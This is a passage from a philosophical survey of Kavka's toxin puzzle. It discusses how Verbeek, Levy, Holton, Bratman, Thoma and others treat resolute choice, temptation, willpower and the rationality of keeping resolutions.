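The agent must first either take Y or give it up, and if she gives it up, she then chooses between X and Z. She likes X best of the three, so she gives up Y, planning to take X. If she now ignores Y, as separability requires, she prefers Z to X. But she cares about everything she could have had, including Y, so Verbeek concludes that she should be resolute and take X.

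This works because lost options matter by her own standard of evaluation. The toxin agent has no such standard. She wants money and health, and in the afternoon she can assess both without considering the night before. So the example shows at most that separability has exceptions, and the toxin agent does not seem to be one.

### Success as a test

Verbeek also criticizes McClennen's appeal to the success of resolute agents, specifically what McClennen called "pragmatic foundationalism". Verbeek takes this to be the view that success is necessary and sufficient to justify a way of choosing.

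The outcome of a single gamble is a poor test of whether it was sensible to take it. If someone who cares only about money can have $1 for sure or a one-in-ten chance of $100, the gamble may be the sensible choice even if she ends up with nothing. Verbeek thinks the same is true of procedures for choosing, and compares them with procedures for forming beliefs. A careful method can lead to a false belief and a silly method to a true one, so the truth of one belief doesn't show whether the method behind it was good.

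The toxin puzzle raises another difficulty for McClennen. The agent profits from being resolute partly because the scanner detects it, and so profits from having a resolute procedure as well as from the acts it recommends. Verbeek's critic of pragmatism objects that the agent then believes resoluteness is rational because the belief is profitable, which is the wrong sort of reason for a belief. The philosopher David Velleman argues more generally that which way of choosing is correct is a theoretical question, since we would already need a correct way of choosing to settle it by a practical choice. Verbeek is more cautious, because a thorough pragmatist will deny that accepting a procedure is a matter of truth.

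Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. A person in Stalin's Russia might live better by believing whatever the party said, and could recognise this while knowing that the evidence didn't support those beliefs. But nobody, Gauthier thinks, can recognise that an act will make her life go better and still judge it irrational by procedures aimed at success. Verbeek replies that this is the wrong comparison. Belief aims at truth, so the parallel is with someone who would hold more true beliefs by ignoring the evidence. She couldn't knowingly do that either, because any reason she had to think a belief true would be evidence for it.

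Verbeek concludes that none of the three ways of choosing is always right. A person tempted to try a highly addictive drug just once should be sophisticated and abstain, because she has good reason to doubt her willpower. Mark, a boy who finds girls disgusting but foresees that he will soon think otherwise, could avoid the change by enrolling in an all-male military school, but he should be myopic and let it happen.

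These examples weaken McClennen's claim that doing better is enough to make a procedure rational, but they do little to support his opponents. Money-pump arguments also appeal to success, as Verbeek notes, and so does the usual argument for preferring sophisticated to myopic choice. Someone who rejects McClennen's argument on these grounds needs another reason to prefer sophisticated choice. Bratman's argument from present control may provide one, since it does not depend on how well sophisticated agents do.

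### A rational intention to do something irrational

Levy grants McClennen and Gauthier more than most critics do, agreeing that it is rational to intend to drink the toxin because the intention is worth a million dollars. But Levy still considers drinking it irrational. The case for drinking depends on the principle that if it is rational to intend to do something in expected circumstances, it is rational to do it when those circumstances arrive. This normally holds because the intention is rational only when the act is, but in the toxin puzzle the intention can be rational even though the act is not.

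One might defend the principle by treating the intention as a promise to oneself. Levy answers that such a promise creates no moral duty, since the agent made it purely for gain and breaking it hurts nobody. At most it gives her a practical reason to drink, based on her overall interests, which she now serves better by not drinking.

Levy accepts Gauthier's view that intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is better than not intending to drink it at all, but questions whether the rationality of a whole course of action makes each part rational. If the course is rational because it has a better result than the alternative course, then drinking should likewise be judged by whether it has a better result than not drinking. Since it does not, a rational course of action can include an irrational act.

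The parity argument is not decisive, because people often judge a part by its place in the whole. Giving up a queen in chess is a good move if it forces checkmate. But the queen sacrifice helps bring about the win, whereas the agent drinks the toxin after she has received the money. To resist Levy, a defender of resolute choice has to say that an act can be rational because it belongs to a rational plan, even when it contributes nothing further to the plan's success. McClennen's appeal to what the agent prefers in the context of her plan is one way of saying this, but it leaves open Gustafsson's question of why she should have that preference.

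### Handing back one dollar

The best counterexample to sophisticated choice is a version of Kavka's offer in which carrying out the intention costs only a dollar. Suppose the billionaire will pay the million tomorrow if the agent intends tonight to hand back one dollar of it when it arrives.

Tomorrow she will prefer $1,000,000 to $999,999, so by backward induction she will keep the dollar. She therefore can't intend tonight to return it, and she gets nothing. It is hard to believe that no rational agent could do better, but the argument from present control does not depend on the size of the cost. It applies equally to one dollar, a day of illness, or $999,999.

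A defender of sophisticated choice can say that a dollar is too small to count as a loss to a millionaire. The billionaire can then ask for a thousand dollars, or any sum just large enough for the millionaire to care about. The defender can also say that most people would hand the dollar back out of gratitude or reluctance to reverse a decision. They probably would, and this may explain much of the example's appeal. But the billionaire can raise the sum until it slightly outweighs those feelings, and refusing a fortune over that slight difference still looks absurd.

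The example counts most strongly against the claim that she cannot rationally form the intention. It is weaker evidence that she should hand over the dollar once she has the money. Levy could accept that the intention is rational and still think that paying is a small mistake.

It also does not follow that every rational agent can win. On this argument, whether an agent can rationally form such an intention depends on how much control she has over forming and keeping her intentions. Presumably few people could sincerely intend to return $999,999, more could intend to return a few thousand dollars, and still more a single dollar, though how many is a question for psychology. An agent who knows that she cannot form the intention has no rational way to win. If she has to return only a dollar, thinks she has a one per cent chance of forming the intention, and would carry it out if she formed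 it, she can expect about $10,000 from trying, so she should try unless the attempt would cost her more than that.

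## Holton on rational resolve, temptation and the toxin

McClennen and Bratman disagree about what the agent should conclude if she thinks again about the vial in the afternoon. Richard Holton, in *Rational Resolve* (2004) and his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), first asks whether she should think again at all. He argues that a person can be rational in keeping a resolution because she never reconsiders it, even if she would rightly drop it on reconsidering. He developed this account for everyday temptation, and it fits the toxin puzzle less well.

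### Resolutions and shifting judgement

Holton defines a resolution as an intention to act together with a second intention not to give up the first under pressures the person expects. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) gives the example of someone who wants to work this evening but knows that by then she will want something else more, so she resolves now to work. She is weak-willed if she gives up her work for the distractions she foresaw, whereas changing her choice of restaurant because of a new craving would make her fickle.

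Holton defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in the face of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Philosophers have usually identified it with akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A man who thinks he ought to give up meat, and cheerfully admits that he never will, is akratic, but people would hardly call him weak-willed. They would say it of someone who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps giving in. Some revisions are reasonable. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, she would be merely stubborn to continue.

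The distinction matters because temptation often changes what a person thinks best. A smoker who takes a cigarette has usually persuaded herself that this one will do no harm. Holton thinks such changes of belief need not be irrational. This makes resistance puzzling, because refusing a cigarette she believes it best to smoke looks like acting against her judgement. Holton answers that the change is only potential as long as she doesn't reconsider, meaning that she would judge smoking best if she thought the matter through.

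Someone giving up smoking can still think about her resolution without reconsidering it. She has to notice when she has picked up a cigarette, and may remind herself why she is stopping. Holton calls this rehearsal. Reconsidering means suspending the resolution, which Holton compares to taking the bolts off a sluice. She may want only to feel the force of the water, but once the bolts are off, she can't hold it back.

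Holton finds support in the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could ring a bell to get one cookie or wait for an adult and get two. Children were worse at waiting when they could see either the one cookie or the two. Some of those who succeeded covered their eyes or sang to themselves, and one took a nap. Holton infers that seeing the cookies prompted the children to reconsider, though it may simply have made them hungrier.

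### A reason not to reopen the question

Holton defends resolve on pragmatic grounds, extending Bratman's point about habits from ordinary intentions to resolutions. He argues that people generally do better if they have a habit of not reopening a resolution under pressures they foresaw, unless they learn something new.

Holton's account has to answer an objection about bootstrapping, the idea that someone could give herself a reason to do something merely by intending to do it. A young, healthy smoker may have good reason to give up soon but no particular reason to do so today. Whether she should smoke this morning then seems to depend entirely on her resolution. She may as well enjoy a cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but she should refuse it if she has resolved to stop today.

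Holton replies that the resolution gives her a strong reason not to reconsider. Once she does reconsider, the resolution is just one consideration among many and may not be enough to stop her smoking. He imagines a god who punishes every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid doing long division. Holton's resolute person similarly protects herself by not reconsidering.

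McClennen's resolute agent can look at the vial of toxin, see that she would be healthier if she left it alone, and still drink because she prefers to complete her plan. In the lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton calls it irrational to reconsider a resolution, decide that one should revise it, and then not revise it. The contrast isn't complete, since Holton notes that McClennen (1990) also discusses the rationality of reconsidering. But Holton doesn't have to explain why someone who has weighed the options again should prefer the plan, though he has to rely on the agent not weighing them again. He denies that this makes rational resolve too fragile, provided that reconsidering takes more than a passing thought.

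### Two habits and the vial

Holton agrees with Bratman that if the agent reconsiders in the afternoon, she should not drink. It is harder to say whether she should reconsider, because two useful habits conflict. One is to reconsider a resolution once its purpose is gone, and she already has her million. The other is not to reconsider under a pressure one foresaw, and she foresaw last night that she would want to avoid the illness. Holton thinks this conflict explains why people's reactions to the puzzle are so uncertain.

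Offers like the billionaire's are so rare that nobody is likely to gain from a general habit of keeping resolutions that have become pointless. The agent also can't decide to apply such a habit when she recognises a toxin case, because by then she is already reconsidering. In his review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Carl Ginet suggests that Holton can therefore agree with Bratman that she should reconsider, though Ginet is unsure that this is Holton's final view.

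Holton also imagines a world where people get the necessities of life by intending to undergo suffering that will be pointless by the time it comes. Parents there would teach their children not to reconsider such intentions, and Holton thinks the resulting habits would be perfectly rational. Parents already do something similar with promises and exchanges of favours, teaching children not to reconsider once somebody has relied on them.

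This makes the rationality of drinking depend on the world in which the agent formed her habits. Kavka's agent has never had such an offer before, and she spends the evening thinking about little else. In ordinary life, she would do better with a habit of ignoring the pressures she foresaw unless her resolution no longer serves its purpose. That habit would still stop a smoker who has resolved to quit from lighting up, because her health is still at stake, and it would spare people effort that no longer achieves anything. A habit of ignoring those pressures even when the purpose has gone would be better only if toxin offers or unenforced bargains were common enough.

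### Regret and the linking principle

Bratman reaches a firmer verdict using what he calls the linking principle. As Holton's lectures quote it, an agent who rationally settles on an intention, and expects to have rational control over carrying it out, will not suppose that she should abandon it when the time comes. Kavka's agent does suppose this, so she can't rationally form the intention to drink.

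The linking principle may rule out too much. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) describes someone who plans to watch one episode of a television programme during a coffee break and then go back to work. After the first episode she will prefer to watch another, and after the second she will wish she had watched only one. If her preferences at the time determine what is rational, she should expect to abandon her plan and to be rational in doing so. The linking principle then prevents her from resolving to stop after one.

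Bratman's solution is a no-regret condition. An agent is rational in keeping a resolution against her present ranking of her options only if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad to have kept it and would regret having abandoned it. The viewer meets both parts of the condition, but Kavka's agent doesn't, because pouring the toxin away would leave her rich and healthy with nothing to regret.

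Holton's counterexample is Yuri, who is in love with both Tonia and Lara. He vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with, and everybody loses trust. All three can see that he should commit to one woman and keep to it. But if Yuri is naturally contented, he will have no regrets whichever woman he ends up with, and if he is naturally discontented, he will have regrets either way. He doesn't meet Bratman's condition in either case. Holton concludes that regret can be a sign that someone has chosen badly, but doesn't make the choice formally irrational.

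Holton prefers a weaker version of the linking principle. A strong version forbids any intention that the agent believes she should revise if she reconsidered it. Holton's version forbids only intentions that she believes she should both reconsider and revise.

He supports the change with the example of a captain whose instruments show an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc to the north-east. She could work out the exact position and fire one missile. But she expects more attacks and wants to save her time for dealing with them, so she plans to fire a barrage across the whole arc. If she reconsidered at the moment of firing, she might well find the position and change her plan. The strong principle would therefore rule out a sensible plan, while the weaker one allows it because she shouldn't reconsider. Holton must therefore reject the idea that people ought to reconsider whenever doing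 so would lead them to revise. Otherwise the weaker principle would forbid everything that the strong one forbids.

Ginet points out that Holton does not explain how the weaker principle separates ordinary resolutions from the toxin resolution, and suggests that they differ in whether the agent expects to make a mistake. At the start of her break, the viewer thinks that preferring a second episode would be a mistake, given her present values and what she knows of the future, so she can rationally hope that habit will stop her from reconsidering. Kavka's agent, by contrast, expects at midnight that her judgement the next afternoon will be correct.

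This explains a good deal, but an expected error can't be the only reason to avoid reconsidering. The captain avoids it to save time, a reason Kavka's agent doesn't have.

Ginet also accepts that someone about to form a toxin resolution should hope she has a tendency not to reconsider, because otherwise she probably can't form the resolution. This is in some tension with his view that she can't rationally hope the tendency will operate. She wants to be a person who will drink, because the million depends on it, but she also knows that drinking will correct no mistake. Ginet's diagnosis explains the second point, but being a person who will drink is still attractive, and McClennen and Gauthier start from that attraction.

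### Shifting and stable preferences

Thoma uses the television example to test McClennen's and Gauthier's arguments. At the start of the break, the viewer would rather watch nothing than two episodes. A sophisticated viewer foresees that after one episode she would go on to a second, so she watches nothing, although at every point she prefers one episode to none.

McClennen's argument seems to fit this case well, because a resolute viewer watches one episode and does better than the sophisticated viewer by all her rankings. Gauthier's test gives the same result. Without her resolution, the viewer would have watched nothing, so even after the first episode she does better by keeping it than by never having made it.

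Thoma objects that the standard for judging a strategy changes with the viewer's preferences. After the first episode, the best strategy by her current preferences is one that lets her watch two. Gauthier later pointed out that a tempted person may want to resist similar temptations in future, so the viewer can still want to watch only one episode tomorrow. But she can satisfy both preferences by adopting a strategy that makes an exception for today.

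McClennen's idea of cooperation between earlier and later selves has a similar difficulty. If the selves are separate agents, the later viewer never agreed to anything, like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. If they are one person, she has simply changed her mind, and holding her to the resolution would be as bizarre as a farmer insisting on keeping his promise to help a neighbour who now prefers to harvest alone. Thoma doubts that the two selves could be close enough for the resolution to be the later one's own, yet separate enough for the earlier one's preferences still to count.

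These objections don't apply to the toxin puzzle, because Kavka's agent ranks the outcomes in the same order throughout and so has a stable standard for comparing strategies. Thoma makes the same point about Gauthier's two farmers. Levy's question, whether a rational course of action makes each act in it rational, remains in dispute.

Thoma's preferred explanation of temptation supports McClennen's view less. The viewer's wish for a second episode may misrepresent what she really cares about. If her underlying desires consistently favour watching only one, stopping is the best way to satisfy them, and we need no special theory of resolve to justify it. Not every change of preference is like this. A woman who resolved not to have an epidural but asks for one in labour may understand her own interests better than before. In the toxin puzzle, there is no reason to think that wanting to avoid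 a day of pain misrepresents what the agent really cares about.

The two kinds of case are therefore hard for opposite reasons. The tempted viewer may well be mistaken, but her current preferences don't show that she should stop. The toxin agent's stable preferences favour being resolute, but she makes no mistake in deciding not to drink. So a defence of resisting temptation may succeed without showing that anyone should drink the toxin.

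### Can a second intention resist temptation?

Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that Holton's resolutions can do what he wants even in ordinary cases. Suppose someone who has resolved not to eat doughnuts is tempted by one. It seems to her that she has a reason to eat it, and so a reason to intend to eat it. She can't rationally hold that intention along with her intention to abstain, so she also seems to have a reason to give up the latter, and therefore to reconsider. But she intends not to reconsider, so to reconsider without violating that intention, she must give it up too. Liberman concludes that the temptation puts equal pressure on both intentions, so the second adds no reliable protection.

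Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People often rationally do things they desire not to do, such as filing their taxes, so a reason to reconsider need not be a reason to give up the desire. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that neither version is adequate, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

Holton can reply that having an apparent reason to reconsider is different from reconsidering. People fail immediately when asked not to think of the number two, but they can easily avoid working out a long multiplication, because it takes several steps. Holton suggests that revising a resolution is more like doing the multiplication. The tempted person may be unable to keep the doughnut out of her mind, but she can refrain from working through the case for eating it.

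Holton also appeals to willpower, which he takes to be a separate faculty that works rather like a muscle. He relies on experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles, and people who had suppressed their emotions during a film let go of a handgrip sooner. He infers that exercising willpower uses it up for a while.

Large replications have found little sign of this effect. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported a study of 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. Participants pressed a key when a word contained the letter "e", but one group had to hold back when another vowel was nearby. Everyone then did a second task that required self-control. The groups differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported results from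 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which was also not statistically significant.

These results weaken Holton's case for a separate faculty that tires with use. They weaken his account of rationality much less, because it depends only on the claim that people can refrain from reconsidering and that refraining usually benefits them. Holton had warned in 2003 that the research was too recent to be secure, and that the depletion experiments did not show that willpower works by blocking reconsideration.

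### Resolutions as reasons

Holton avoids treating resolutions as reasons for the acts themselves. Bales and Handfield (2021), in *Resolutions provide reasons*, think he gives up the idea that they are reasons too soon. Their example is the Cookie Monster, who resolves to eat cookies only at weekends. On Monday, temptation leads him to believe that he can stop after one. If someone asks why he refuses a cookie, he can naturally answer that he resolved to.

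On their view, a resolution that someone has rationally formed and retained changes how much his other reasons count. The Cookie Monster may still think the cookies delicious, but their deliciousness no longer counts in favour of eating them. This doesn't let people create reasons for absurd acts. Resolving to stab oneself, for example, is normally irrational, so the resolution would provide no reason to do it.

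This brings resolve closer to McClennen's version, since the Cookie Monster can look at the cookies again and still have a good reason to refuse. But it doesn't help Kavka's agent. Bales and Handfield argue that people should normally drop a resolution once they have achieved its purpose. For example, someone who resolves to mark essays until midnight to meet a deadline should stop at eleven if she has finished. By the afternoon, Kavka's agent has either won the money or missed it, so even if she could rationally form the resolution, she should drop it.

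Bales and Handfield accept that Gauthier's supporters may reject this step. They also offer no general account of when it is rational to retain a resolution, so their theory leaves open much of what Holton tries to explain through good habits.

### Breaking a decision without revising it

In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler describes a kind of temptation that refusing to reconsider a decision cannot prevent. He gives the example of deciding to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He spends the morning drinking coffee, answering email, staring at the bookshelf and reformatting the bibliography, and adds only a paragraph and a footnote. He never takes the decision back, because each distraction seems compatible with getting the writing done. Schwenkler argues that Holton and Bratman overlook such cases because they concentrate on decisions that determine exactly what a person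 must do.

Holton's idea of rehearsal is a partial answer, since a writer who keeps her resolution in mind may notice that she has drifted from it. But she still has to judge whether another trip to the bookshelf counts as writing, and she can't settle that by refusing to reconsider her resolution. Kavka's agent doesn't have this difficulty, because drinking the toxin is a definite act and she can hardly mistake leaving the vial alone for drinking it.
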